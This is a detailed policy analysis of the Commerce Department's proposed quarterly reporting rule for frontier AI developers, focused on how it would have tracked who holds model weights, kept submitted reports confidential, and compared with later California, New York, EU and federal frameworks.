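Suppose BIS had finalized the rule in time for April 2025. A US developer with no large cluster of its own rents one for a training run from 1 June to 30 September 2025 and plans no other runs. Suppose also that BIS sends its questions two weeks after each notice.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | The developer notifies BIS of the planned run |
| 29 April | BIS sends its questions, including those on weights |
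| 29 May | The answers are due (30 days) |
| 5 June | BIS tells the developer that its answer on weights is incomplete |
| 19 June | The corrected answer is due (14 days) |
| 24 June | BIS asks which company runs the backup servers |
| 1 July | The clarification is due (7 days) |
| 15 July | The developer notifies BIS that the run will continue until 30 September |
| 29 July | BIS sends a second set of questions |
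| 28 August | The second set of answers is due |
| 30 September | Training ends |
| 15 October | The developer affirms that it has no applicable activities |
| 15 January 2026 to 15 January 2027 | It sends five more affirmations, one each quarter |
| 15 April 2027 | It sends its seventh and last affirmation |

The first round takes 77 days, most of a quarter, even though BIS works quickly. The affirmations are much less work, since the developer just sends an email each time stating that it has nothing to report.

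BIS would send questions only after a notice, not after an affirmation. In this example, BIS gets its last answers about the weights on 28 August 2025, a month before the developer finishes training. It learns who holds the checkpoints and perhaps where the developer intends to store the final version. It never asks who has the finished model, even though that is the copy most worth stealing.

### Past activities or only planned ones

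This result depends on how one reads the rule, because BIS described the notices in two ways. BIS wrote in the Federal Register preamble, the explanation that precedes a regulation's text, that companies would report activities "that occurred during that quarter" as well as those planned for the next six months. But the clause on notices covered only activities planned in the six months after the notice. Once a rule is final, its text binds companies, and the preamble mostly helps to interpret unclear wording.

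The wording left it somewhat unclear which period a notice covered. The duty to notify applied to any company that "engages in" an applicable activity, as well as to those that planned to. BIS also labeled the 15 April notice "Q1", which makes more sense for a report on the quarter that has just ended.

Readers of the proposal disagreed about whether notices had to cover past activities as well as planned ones, but did not remark on the conflict. Steptoe told its clients that a notice had to include the past quarter's activities, while Winston & Strawn described notices of planned activities only. Another law firm, Paul, Weiss, used a third version from BIS's request for comments, which defines an applicable activity as "developing, or having the intent to develop" a model or cluster above the thresholds. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, which the nonprofit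 Future of Life Institute submitted to BIS, took the rule to cover both past and planned activities and argued that even this was too little. MIRI mentioned only planned activities.

The difference matters most for short training runs. Suppose a company decides on 20 April to train a model and starts on 1 May. A run at the threshold might take 39 days, so it would finish around 9 June. On 15 July the company is not training anything and has no plans to. If notices cover only plans, it never has to tell BIS about the run, but if they also cover the past quarter, BIS learns of the run in July and can ask who holds the weights.

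In the longer example, the preamble's version would have required one more notice, on 15 October 2025. BIS would then have asked its questions again and received answers about the finished weights by 28 November. The seven affirmations would have run from January 2026 to July 2027. BIS could have settled the matter by adding a few words to the clause on notices, and it would have learned more about weights from that change than from most of what commenters proposed.

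### After the seventh affirmation

After sending seven affirmations in a row, the developer would have owed BIS nothing more until it had a new applicable activity. Holding weights was not an applicable activity, so the developer could then have sold them, licensed them to a foreign company or moved them to another cloud provider without telling BIS, even if customers were still using the model.

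BIS was inconsistent about the affirmations too. Under the preamble, a company would affirm that it had "no additions, updates, or changes" to the information in its last report, but under the text of section 702.7, it would affirm only that it had no applicable activities. Suppose the developer licenses its model to a second cloud company in November 2025. In January 2026 it could truthfully make the second statement, since signing a license is neither training a model nor acquiring a cluster, but not the first, because its last answer about who possesses the weights would be out of date. The law firms again disagreed. Paul, Weiss told clients they would be affirming that they had nothing new to report, while Wilson Sonsini told clients they would be affirming that they had no new covered business.

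The seven-quarter limit would rarely have mattered for the leading developers, because they train large models one after another and each new notice would have restarted the count. It would have mattered more for a company that had fallen behind, run out of money or been taken over. The weights of such companies are also the most likely to change hands, perhaps in a bankruptcy sale to a buyer with no duty to report.

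BIS gave no reason for stopping at seven quarters, but a reasonable one is that old weights lose commercial value quickly. At the rate of progress that MIRI estimated, a rival could match the developer's model by April 2027 with about a fifth of the computing power. After a few more years, the government would be keeping records on models that few people would want to steal.

This argument is weaker for the dangers that Biden's order mainly addressed. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon doesn't become less helpful when better models exist. Rivals' progress also doesn't matter to a thief who can't afford to train a model. It would have made more sense for the duty to end when the developer published or deleted the weights, or when BIS decided that the model was no longer dangerous.

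### What the reports would cost

BIS estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year "aggregated across all new respondents", and it thought that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds. Three trade groups calculated that this came to about 333 hours a year per company, or 83 hours a quarter, and told BIS that the estimate was too low.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which had surveyed its members, argued that a company would need to involve the staff who run its computing infrastructure and build and test its models, the business teams that forecast customers' demand for computing, and lawyers to support them. The Chamber didn't list security staff, who would presumably have had to answer the questions about protecting weights. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, wrote that the estimate "vastly underestimates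 the time and resource intensity involved". SIIA also cited its members' experience. None of the three gave its own figure.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also mistakenly described 333 hours as the maximum per company. That figure is the lowest average that fits BIS's estimate of 5,000 total hours, because it is based on 15 companies, BIS's upper limit. With five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours.

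The Chamber wanted reports only once a year, while CCIA and SIIA would have accepted one or two a year. CCIA also wanted companies to have 60 days to answer BIS's questions instead of 30.

These objections are not very convincing on cost alone. Suppose BIS underestimated the hours by a factor of ten, so that each of 15 companies needed 3,333 hours a year. At $200 an hour, each company would spend about $670,000 a year, which is less than 1% of the reported cost of training GPT-4. The Center for AI Policy agreed with BIS that compliance would cost little compared with developing large models, and it supported the quarterly schedule. SIIA worried about start-ups, but a start-up that can afford a training run above the threshold can also afford to file the reports.

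The trade groups' argument about the government's workload was stronger. SIIA warned that BIS might collect so much information that it became less useful, and CCIA warned that officials would have to review it too quickly. Fifteen companies reporting four times a year would produce 60 sets of answers, each of which might need corrections and clarifications. The answers would also be technical, and most of BIS's staff had other work, so officials might not have time to read even a careful description of a company's security.

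All three groups also asked BIS whether companies had to keep reporting computing clusters they had already reported and were still using, and CCIA and SIIA asked the same about models. The text of the rule seems not to require it, because running a finished model is not training, and a company that has owned a cluster for a year is no longer "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of it. Biden's order was broader on clusters, since it also covered anyone who simply possessed one. CCIA proposed letting companies "affirm continued operation" of a model or cluster, without filing a detailed report, when nothing had changed.

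### Calls for faster and fuller reports

Other commenters thought BIS was asking for too little. In the Future of Life Institute's submission, the most detailed of these, Chaudhry argued that a report on one quarter has limited use without context, since officials can't judge a planned model without knowing how the company protects the ones it already has. Chaudhry therefore recommended that a company's first report cover all its applicable activities and all its safety and security measures up to that date, and that each later report describe changes to those measures for past, current and planned models.

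Chaudhry also wanted companies to tell BIS within one week if a model showed a dangerous ability that nobody could reasonably have expected from the plans already reported. Such abilities can emerge within days, long before the next quarterly notice. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, proposed a similar requirement with a five-day limit.

If a company decided mid-quarter to start a large training run that was not in its last notice, MIRI wanted it to tell BIS within about one business week. Otherwise, MIRI argued, companies would have a reason to start risky runs right after reporting. MIRI also thought BIS should shorten the interval between reports if training runs became shorter. It found quarterly notices appropriate and said that anything less frequent than every six months would be insufficient, so the twice-yearly reports that CCIA and SIIA suggested would have met its minimum.

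The youth advocacy group Encode Justice supported the rule in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, calling it "narrow" and "non-burdensome" and finding quarterly reports generally adequate. But it cited press reports that a leading developer had given its safety team only nine days to test a new model, and that the team had judged the model unsafe after its release. BIS might not have learned of this for two and a half months. Encode Justice wanted BIS to be able to request information outside the schedule in the two weeks before or after a large training run and in the two weeks before a model's release. BIS arguably had this power already, since it had sent its January 2024 survey without a quarterly rule, but it had no way of knowing when to ask.

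A company might mislead BIS or, if its staff honestly disagreed about how to interpret a test, report only the view that suited it. A confidential channel for employees would have helped with both problems. Chaudhry said researchers are usually the first to notice a dangerous ability and may fear retaliation if they raise it inside the company. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed opening a voluntary channel to third parties as well as staff.

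Palisade Research proposed that BIS also interview employees every quarter. BIS would choose them from a staff list, across several teams, so that the company couldn't pick who was interviewed. Each company would also have to confirm that it had told its staff about the channel for reporting concerns and that its nondisclosure agreements would not stop them from using it.

### Changes that would have helped BIS track the weights

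Most of these proposals were about how dangerous a model was, and fewer would have given BIS more information about who held the weights. For example, with the one-week notice of an unforeseen ability, such as excellence at finding software vulnerabilities, officials would have learned sooner that a model's weights were worth protecting, but not where the copies were. MIRI's notice of unplanned training runs would have helped a little more, because a new run produces new weights that BIS could have asked about.

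The employee channel was probably the most valuable addition, because BIS planned to rely on companies' own accounts. An engineer who knows that a colleague moved weights to an unapproved server is better placed to correct a report than any official in Washington. Palisade Research wanted staff to be able to tell BIS when their company's reports were inaccurate. The IAPS version could also have reached people at a cloud provider or storage firm, who may know about copies that the developer has forgotten. Neither version would have burdened companies much. The interviews would have taken more time, mostly for BIS, but this was manageable with at most 15 companies.

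Some of the most useful suggestions were questions that BIS could have asked without changing the rule. MIRI wanted developers to describe who had access to their weights, how they vetted new employees, and what they did when someone left. It also wanted them to report recent security incidents and "near-misses", and to give details of recently departed employees, especially those who had had access to sensitive information. The question about incidents would have partly made up for the lack of any duty to report a theft. The question about departures is harder to justify, because it might mean giving the government the names of people not suspected of anything. A developer could instead have reported how many people with access had left and whether it had checked what they copied before leaving.

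The full first report Chaudhry proposed would have helped mainly with companies that BIS had missed in January 2024, because the others had already described their protections in the survey. The request for updates on past models matters more, because a developer would have had to keep telling BIS how it protected older weights for as long as it was filing reports, even if all its new notices were about something else. Chaudhry also wanted developers to report which hardware they had used for training, so BIS could have matched each developer with the owner of the cluster and asked both about the copies left on the machines.

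The trade groups' proposals would mainly have saved companies money. Allowing 60 days to answer instead of 30 would have delayed the answers by a month, a small loss if it improved them. Annual reports would have caused a more serious delay. With quarterly notices, BIS might not learn of a new copy of the weights for about four and a half months, if the developer made the copy just after answering one set of questions and took the full 30 days to answer the next. With annual notices and 60 days to answer, it might take more than 14 months.

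Still, quarterly reports were not a very good way to track weights. A developer might go two years without giving anyone new a copy and then license its model to three companies in a month. A better rule would have required a full list of copies once a year, and notice within a week whenever a new organization received the weights or the developer suspected a theft. This would have taken less work than four rounds of questions and given BIS more information. Neither the trade groups nor the Future of Life Institute, MIRI or Encode Justice suggested it.

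SIIA asked BIS to collect only information narrowly tailored to national defense. Granting that request could have made things worse, because BIS had never tied its questions about who owned and possessed weights to national defense, so they would have been easy to cut.

CCIA's proposal, though meant to reduce paperwork, came closest to a simple solution to the seven-quarter problem. With a quarterly affirmation from the developer that a model was still in operation, BIS would at least have known that the weights existed and whom to ask about them. BIS could have added a line confirming that the same organizations still held copies, and required the affirmation for as long as the developer kept the weights. But CCIA proposed the affirmation only as a replacement for a detailed report that a company already owed.

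### No final rule

BIS had issued no final rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, so no company ever had to file a quarterly notice. Winston & Strawn had expected a final rule "likely in 2025". If BIS had finished within three months of the end of the comment period, companies might have sent their first notices on 15 January 2025. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. In eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's online edition of the commerce regulations, the part on industry surveys still ended at section 702.6 on 20 July 2026.

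## How the reports themselves were to be protected

BIS never received quarterly reports, but it did hold companies' answers to the January 2024 survey and had to keep them from leaking. A full answer to the questions about weights would include where each copy was, who could read it and how it was defended, all of which a thief would also want to know.

A thief who obtained the report from the hypothetical developer with 18 sets of weights could learn that a second cloud company runs licensed copies in two data centers, and whether that company's security is weaker than the developer's. Without the report, the thief would have to discover both independently.

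The report would also be much easier to steal than the weights. A 30-page document might take up 200 kilobytes, a ten-millionth of the 2 terabytes in one set of the weights. Under RAND's suggested limit of 1 gigabyte of outgoing data a month, a thief would need decades to copy the weights but could copy 5,000 such reports in the first month.

BIS could have held reports from as many as 15 companies, so one break-in might have exposed them all. But the reports would not contain any weights, so a thief would still have to get past a developer's defenses, and the details would go out of date as companies moved their copies of the weights.

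### What section 705(d) forbids

Section 705(d) of the DPA protects information that the president deems confidential or whose supplier asks for confidential treatment. Officials may not publish or disclose it unless the president determines that withholding it is against the interest of national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule risks the same penalties as someone who willfully refuses to answer.

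BIS added this protection to its own regulations in a rule published in the Federal Register in July 2015. Under section 702.3, BIS automatically deems all survey answers confidential, and companies can also request confidentiality themselves. The power to make an exception has passed from the president to the Secretary of Commerce and then to the under secretary who runs BIS. The under secretary could therefore have decided to release answers that the bureau itself had collected, and neither the act nor the regulation required consulting the company first.

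The quarterly notices would have fitted awkwardly into this arrangement because section 702.3 covers information that companies submit "in response to a survey", and companies would have sent the notices without receiving a survey. BIS wrote in the preamble to the proposed rule that it would treat everything submitted as confidential, but did not include this in the text of section 702.7. A company could have protected itself by adding a sentence to its email requesting confidential treatment, which would have made section 705(d) apply directly.

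BIS defined "confidential" by reference to section 705(d) specifically to distinguish it from "classified." Classified documents are subject to rules on cleared staff, secure storage and separate networks. Section 705(d) only forbids disclosure, so any other protection would have had to come from the general federal rules on computer security.

The law also doesn't restrict what officials may do with the answers. BIS tells recipients of another survey that their answers won't affect their eligibility for government funding, but it gave AI developers no such assurance in the proposed rule.

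It is also unclear how long the reports must stay secret. If the act expires, the president can keep collecting information for two years, but Congress set no similar period for the ban on disclosure. A company that reported while the ban was in force would have a good argument that the ban still covers its report. The act preserves lawsuits over rights that arose before it expired, but a leak after that date would be harder to prosecute.

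### Freedom of information requests

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The two that matter most for companies' answers are Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute specifically protects, and Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

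To qualify under Exemption 3, a statute must leave the agency no discretion to release the records, set particular criteria for withholding them, or refer to particular types of records. According to a Department of Justice guide, courts look for this in the statute's own words, not in an agency's interpretation. Statutes passed since late 2009 must also specifically cite Exemption 3, but section 705(d) is older, so this requirement does not apply to it.

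Section 705(d) probably qualifies. The case is strongest when a company has requested confidentiality, because disclosure is then automatically banned unless there is a finding about national defense. When the protection depends on officials deeming the information confidential, a requester could argue that those officials had too much discretion. In 2015, BIS described the company's own request as likely redundant, but it may be the better protection under FOIA.

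By 2024, courts had apparently not settled whether section 705(d) of the DPA qualifies under Exemption 3 of the FOIA. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2024) includes the DPA's separate rule on foreign-investment filings, which a federal court in South Carolina accepted in 2021, and the confidentiality rule for export licenses, which three appeals courts have accepted. It does not include section 705(d), but it leaves out statutes that no court has considered as well as those that courts have rejected.

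Agencies rarely use section 705(d) to refuse requests. According to the Department of Justice's *Statutes Used by Federal Departments and Agencies in Conjunction with Exemption 3*, Commerce cited it once in fiscal year 2024 and no other agency cited it. The Justice Department doesn't say what Commerce withheld.

Companies' answers would very probably be protected from disclosure even if a court rejected section 705(d). In 2019 the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential under Exemption 4 at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A list of where a developer stores its weights fits that description easily, and section 702.3 provides the assurance.

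| Record | Grounds for withholding | Would a requester get it? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's survey answers | Section 705(d) and Exemption 4 | Almost certainly not |
| An emailed quarterly notice | Exemption 4, and section 705(d) if the developer asked for it | Almost certainly not |
| BIS's internal analysis of the answers | The same, plus Exemption 5 for internal deliberations | Perhaps a few passages |
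| Memos on the survey's legal basis | Exemption 5, which also covers lawyers' advice | Perhaps in part |
| The blank questionnaire | None obvious | Probably |

The trade groups still wanted more certainty. SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether the reports would be exempt from FOIA, and CCIA wanted the rule to say that they were. Such a statement would have reassured companies, but it would have had little legal force. BIS can't create an exemption by regulation, so only Congress could have settled the question.

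Judges also check BIS's reasons for withholding records. In a separate case about an export-control committee that BIS chairs, the agency found 553 pages of relevant records and withheld all of them. It later released 10 pages in full and 124 in part, and then seven more, according to the trade publication WorldECR (2025). The court ruled that BIS had not adequately explained why some records were classified and had read Exemption 3 too broadly. Those records concerned the government's own decisions, though, and BIS could much more easily justify withholding a company's answers about its security.

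### The lawsuit over the legal basis

Americans for Prosperity Foundation, the free-market group that later objected to the proposed rule, filed FOIA requests about the reporting scheme but didn't ask for companies' answers. On 14 November 2023 it asked Commerce for records showing what law allowed the government to demand the reports. According to the group's *Complaint* (2024), it also wanted emails to and from Raimondo, four other named officials and anyone supervising the AI requirements, if they contained certain keywords. One set paired "artificial intelligence" with the Defense Production Act, and another with the White House or Biden. In a second request, the group asked NIST for records on how the AI Safety Institute was set up.

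The Department of Commerce (2023) replied the next day that it would need extra time, partly because it had to collect records from field facilities or other separate offices. It also declined to search for supervisors' emails unless the foundation gave their names or job titles. The foundation calculated that the deadline passed on 28 December without a decision.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation sued Commerce and NIST in the federal court in Washington on 10 January 2024, before BIS had sent the survey, so there were no answers to ask for yet. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach* (2024) announced the suit on 26 January, the day BIS sent the survey. The announcement also gives 26 January as the filing date, but the court's stamp on the complaint shows 10 January.

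It is unclear what Commerce released as a result. BIS published its legal argument in September 2024, eight months after the foundation sued, so the public got an answer to the main question. But BIS wrote that argument to justify a new rule, and the emails could have shown whether officials had worked out their reasoning before or after Biden signed the order. The request was reasonable, because none of these records would have helped anyone steal weights.

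### Email, passwords and storage

Companies would have emailed the quarterly notices to BIS, and these would probably have revealed little about weights. BIS left the method for sending the detailed answers to later instructions.

SIIA objected to using email for sensitive information about AI models, particularly "encrypting email attachments and separately emailing the attachment password". BIS had not mentioned this method in the proposed rule, so companies had probably used it to answer the January survey. It protects the file if someone intercepts only one of the two messages, but an intruder who gets into the inbox, perhaps months later, finds both the encrypted file and its password.

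Sending the password by phone would be better, although the file would stay in the inbox and anyone with the password could open it. Public-key encryption would be more secure. BIS would publish a key that can only lock files and keep the matching key that unlocks them on a computer with no internet connection. An intruder in the email system would then be unable to read the files. This technology is standard and would have cost BIS very little.

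SIIA suggested a secure website modeled on the one that CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, uses to collect software makers' statements about their security practices. It also wanted BIS to keep the reports in an isolated environment, with careful control over access and limits on copying data out. It cited recent breaches of government-held information but named none. CCIA also wanted something safer than email, and it asked BIS to describe its security measures in the rule itself.

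Isolation is the most important of these requests, because a website protects a report only during submission. Limits on copying would need to be much stricter than those for weights, since a report is a smaller file than many photographs. BIS could have let a few named officials read the reports on machines with no email and no way to attach a drive.

Both trade groups also wanted BIS to collect as little as possible. This is sensible up to a point, since collecting less leaves less to steal, but it conflicts with the purpose of the reports. BIS's regulations treat an answer as inadequate if it gives only totals where the survey asks for specifics. For the questions about weights, officials needed to know which companies held copies, in which countries, and roughly how well they guarded them. They had much less use for street addresses, network diagrams or the names of staff with access.

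BIS could have used its power to inspect records to check those details. An official could have read the network diagram at the developer's office and taken away a short note on whether the defenses matched the written answer.

BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" in its proposed rule and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. By then it had held the survey answers for months. The DPA would have required BIS to respond in writing to the comments when it issued a final rule, but it never issued one, so SIIA's criticism of the emailed passwords never got a public reply.

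### The cost of secrecy

The secrecy rules could have made the reports less useful even to the government. If a developer's report had shown that its cloud provider let too many administrators read the memory of the machines running the model, officials would have wanted to warn other developers using that provider. But the warning might have disclosed the first developer's information, and its consent might not have been enough, because BIS deems all answers confidential whether or not the company asks. The under secretary would then have had to find that withholding the information was against the interest of national defense. That finding would have been easy to justify for a serious flaw, but not for the minor weaknesses that make up most security problems.

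Congress would also have had trouble using the reports in public. Section 705 of the act, as published on govinfo, the government's publishing site, contains no exception for lawmakers. A committee could probably have negotiated a private briefing, but its members could not have cited the reports in a hearing on whether to make the scheme permanent.

Finding out whether reporting improved security would have required comparing at least two rounds of answers from the same companies. BIS had conducted only one survey, so even its own staff couldn't have measured a change. Quarterly reports would have let officials make that comparison, but the public, including outside researchers, would still have had to rely on what officials said about the results.

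The answers should still stay confidential, because the harm from a public list of where the most valuable weights are would far outweigh any benefit to research. But BIS could have published the blank questionnaire, the number of companies that replied and the number of answers it returned as incomplete, none of which would have revealed anything about a particular company. It could also have asked the department's inspector general to check whether staff followed up on weaknesses, and published the conclusions without the details.

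Companies could also have said more publicly. Section 705(d) restricts what happens to information the government holds, and it doesn't stop a developer from describing its own security. A developer could have announced that it had given BIS a complete list of its copies of the weights and that an outside firm had checked the list, without revealing where the copies were.

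## The January 2025 rescission and the rules that followed

Donald Trump first promised to cancel Biden's AI order at a campaign event in Iowa in December 2023, about five weeks after Biden signed it. Republicans repeated the pledge in their July 2024 platform, where they called the order dangerous and said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. Since then, California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that touch on the security of model weights, and Trump has set up a voluntary review of new models. But US officials have had no clear replacement for the order's reporting on who holds the weights.

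### One line among 78

*Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Executive Order 14148, Federal Register, 2025) revoked 78 orders and memoranda, including Biden's AI order at section 2(ggg). In a short opening section explaining the revocations, Trump objected to diversity programs and border policy and blamed "climate extremism" for inflation and excessive regulation, but he didn't mention AI.

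Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, which CustomsMobile, a legal reference site, reprints in full. He wrote that some existing AI policies were "barriers to American AI innovation" and that AI systems should be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The complaint about bias fits the civil rights and equity parts of Biden's order, but it doesn't seem to apply to a confidential questionnaire about server security. The complaint about innovation could apply to the reports, though Trump didn't single them out.

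Trump also told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review every action agencies had taken under Biden's order and identify any that might obstruct American "global AI dominance". Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so. Until then, they had to grant companies every exemption the rules allowed. Executive Order 14148 had already given the directors of the domestic and economic policy councils a similar job. Neither order required anyone to publish the results, so it is unclear what the reviewers decided about the AI reports.

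### What the revocation undid

An executive order is an instruction from the president to his officials, so once Trump withdrew Biden's, the Secretary of Commerce no longer had to collect anything. But BIS had sent the January 2024 survey under section 705, and Trump left intact "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". A company that had skipped a question in 2024 therefore arguably still owed BIS an answer, though BIS had little reason to pursue it. No company had to report anything new, so when xAI released Grok-3 the following month, it did not have to tell Commerce who held the weights of the model, which was probably the first above the threshold.

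BIS doesn't appear to have published a notice withdrawing the proposed rule for quarterly reports, and it loses nothing by leaving the rule dormant because a proposal isn't binding. In the text that AGORA reproduces, BIS cited three sources of authority for the rule: the DPA, Obama's 2012 order delegating the survey power to Commerce, and Biden's AI order. Trump revoked only the last of these, so BIS could in principle delete that citation and finish the rule. It would probably need to start again, though, because its reasoning and its count of companies date from 2024 and the public has had no chance to comment on anything since. Finishing the rule would also go against the policy in Executive Order 14179.

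Companies' earlier answers presumably remain in BIS's files, since Trump didn't order them destroyed and federal agencies generally can't discard records except on an approved schedule. The confidentiality rules in section 705(d) still apply because they don't depend on Biden's order. The answers are now nearly three years old and describe data centers and models that companies have since replaced. They would mainly be useful as a baseline if BIS surveyed the same companies again.

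Commerce could send that survey without a new presidential order, because the DPA and the 2012 delegation both survived the revocation. The Pentagon's threat to use the DPA against Anthropic in February 2026 suggests that Trump's officials had no objection to the act itself. Section 705 is more at risk from its own expiry date than from anything Trump signed in January 2025.

### The export rule on model weights

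In Biden's last full week in office, BIS issued one other rule that covered weights, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export regulation that mostly concerned advanced chips. It also added a control on AI model weights, under the classification number 4E091, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The control covered the weights of models trained with computing power above a set threshold. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that Biden's 2023 order also used a computing threshold. Models that anyone could download were exempt.

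Under the export rule, BIS would have learned about a new foreign copy of the weights before the developer made it, because a company that needs an export license has to tell BIS who will receive the item, where it is going and what it is for. The quarterly reports might have omitted the copy or disclosed it only months later. A willful violation of export law can also bring up to 20 years in prison, compared with one year under the DPA.

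But the rule would not have covered most copies. Suppose the hypothetical developer with 18 sets of weights keeps 17 in the United States and one in Ireland. The 17 need no license because they never leave the country. The set in Ireland would probably not have needed an individual license either, because BIS made an exception for companies from the United States and about 18 close allies. Ireland was one of those allies, and an American company runs the Irish data center. The rule mainly restricted sending weights to less trusted countries, and officials would have learned little from it about how well the copies at home were guarded.

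Companies never had to comply with the rule. In May 2025, days before the 15 May compliance date, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told BIS's enforcement staff not to enforce it. BIS sent a final replacement rule to the White House budget office on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Freifeld (2026), reporting for Reuters, quoted a former official who thought the withdrawal reflected disagreements within the administration. Commerce had just called Biden's framework "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", but people who had seen the draft replacement told Reuters that it also seemed quite burdensome.

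The Akin headline is therefore slightly premature. BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls* notes that the government's regulatory agenda still listed the formal rescission as planned. The control on weights seems to have remained in the regulations but unenforced.

### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and most of its duties took effect in January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's order. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must each publish a framework describing, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

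SB 53 is stronger than Biden's reporting requirement because it covers insiders, whom Biden's requirement didn't mention, and makes companies follow their own frameworks. A company that promises to have two people approve every new copy of the weights breaks the law if it lets one engineer approve a copy alone. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The description is a weak source of information because it is public, and no sensible company would publish details that would help a thief. SB 53 lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. A developer can therefore say publicly that it encrypts its weights and limits access to them, which could describe any of RAND's security levels. It does not have to say who owns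 or possesses the weights.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The definition includes unauthorized access to weights and their theft, but only if death or bodily injury results. A developer would not have to report under this rule that a foreign intelligence service had copied its model if nobody was killed or injured as a result. Large developers also send the same office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are the closest equivalent in American law to the quarterly reports that BIS proposed, but they don't cover where copies of the weights are held.

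New York nearly adopted a better rule on theft. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to report the theft or accidental release of weights within 72 hours if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Developers still have 72 hours to report, but the definition of an incident now largely follows California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

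Both state laws also face opposition in Washington. According to The Next Web, Trump spent the first year of his second term focused on stopping states from regulating AI.

### The European code of practice

The EU comes closest to requiring a full list of copies of a model's weights. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The July 2025 code of practice sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still satisfy the act some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

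Under that chapter, a signatory states which attackers it intends to stop, including at least insiders and outside groups that aren't states, which is roughly RAND's SL3. The signatory also keeps a secure internal register of every stored copy of its unreleased weights, across all devices and locations, and sets up alerts for when someone copies the weights to a device it doesn't manage. For the hypothetical developer, the register would have 18 entries, and compiling it might reveal a nineteenth copy that managers didn't know about.

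Signatories to the European code must protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. BIS would have let a company stop reporting after seven quarters with no reportable activity, even if it still had the weights. The European end point makes more sense, because unpublished weights are worth stealing for as long as a copy exists. The code doesn't require this protection for models less capable than one whose weights are already public.

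The register stays inside the company, but the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that includes the developer's security measures and explains how they meet its stated goal. It must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. The hypothetical developer that discovered a theft on 16 April would have to tell the AI Office by 21 April, while under BIS's proposed rule it might not have reported the theft until August.

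Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents and to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. This is a far stronger incentive than the DPA's $10,000 fine. But the act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it probably doesn't cover a model that a developer keeps for its own researchers, even if that model's weights are the company's most valuable. Developers also send their answers to Brussels, and American officials have no automatic right to see them.

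### From the AI Safety Institute to a secret framework

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It continued to test models under voluntary agreements and could not require developers to do anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic provided no public transparency and left out other leading developers. Officials also did not learn from those agreements who had copies of the weights, and the renaming did not change this.

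Trump created a second channel on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. There is no computing threshold. Commerce is only consulted on the design of the process, through NIST, and BIS has no role.

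Trump came closest to addressing weights in a clause on how the government should handle the models. Under the text in the Federal Register, officials' access would come with conditions on secrecy, computer security, insider threats, intellectual property and how the model could be used. In context, these conditions appear to protect the developer's model while officials have access to it. Biden had wanted companies to tell the government how they guarded the weights, and on this reading Trump wanted the government to promise companies that it would guard them too. A complete scheme would need both the companies' reports and the government's promise.

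Officials finished a framework setting out the details by the 1 August deadline but have not published it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given the administration feedback on a draft. According to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models. During the review, a model would stay in a high-security environment, employees would have limited access to it, and detailed logs would record who had used it.

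Those logs could serve as a custody record, but Axios doesn't say who would keep them or which copies they would cover. Logs that the government keeps for a copy on its own machines would cover only one copy among many. If the developer has to keep logs for all its copies and hand them over, officials might learn more about the weights than they did from Biden's survey. Axios also doesn't make clear whose employees would lose access, although the nonprofit Protect Democracy takes it to mean the developer's.

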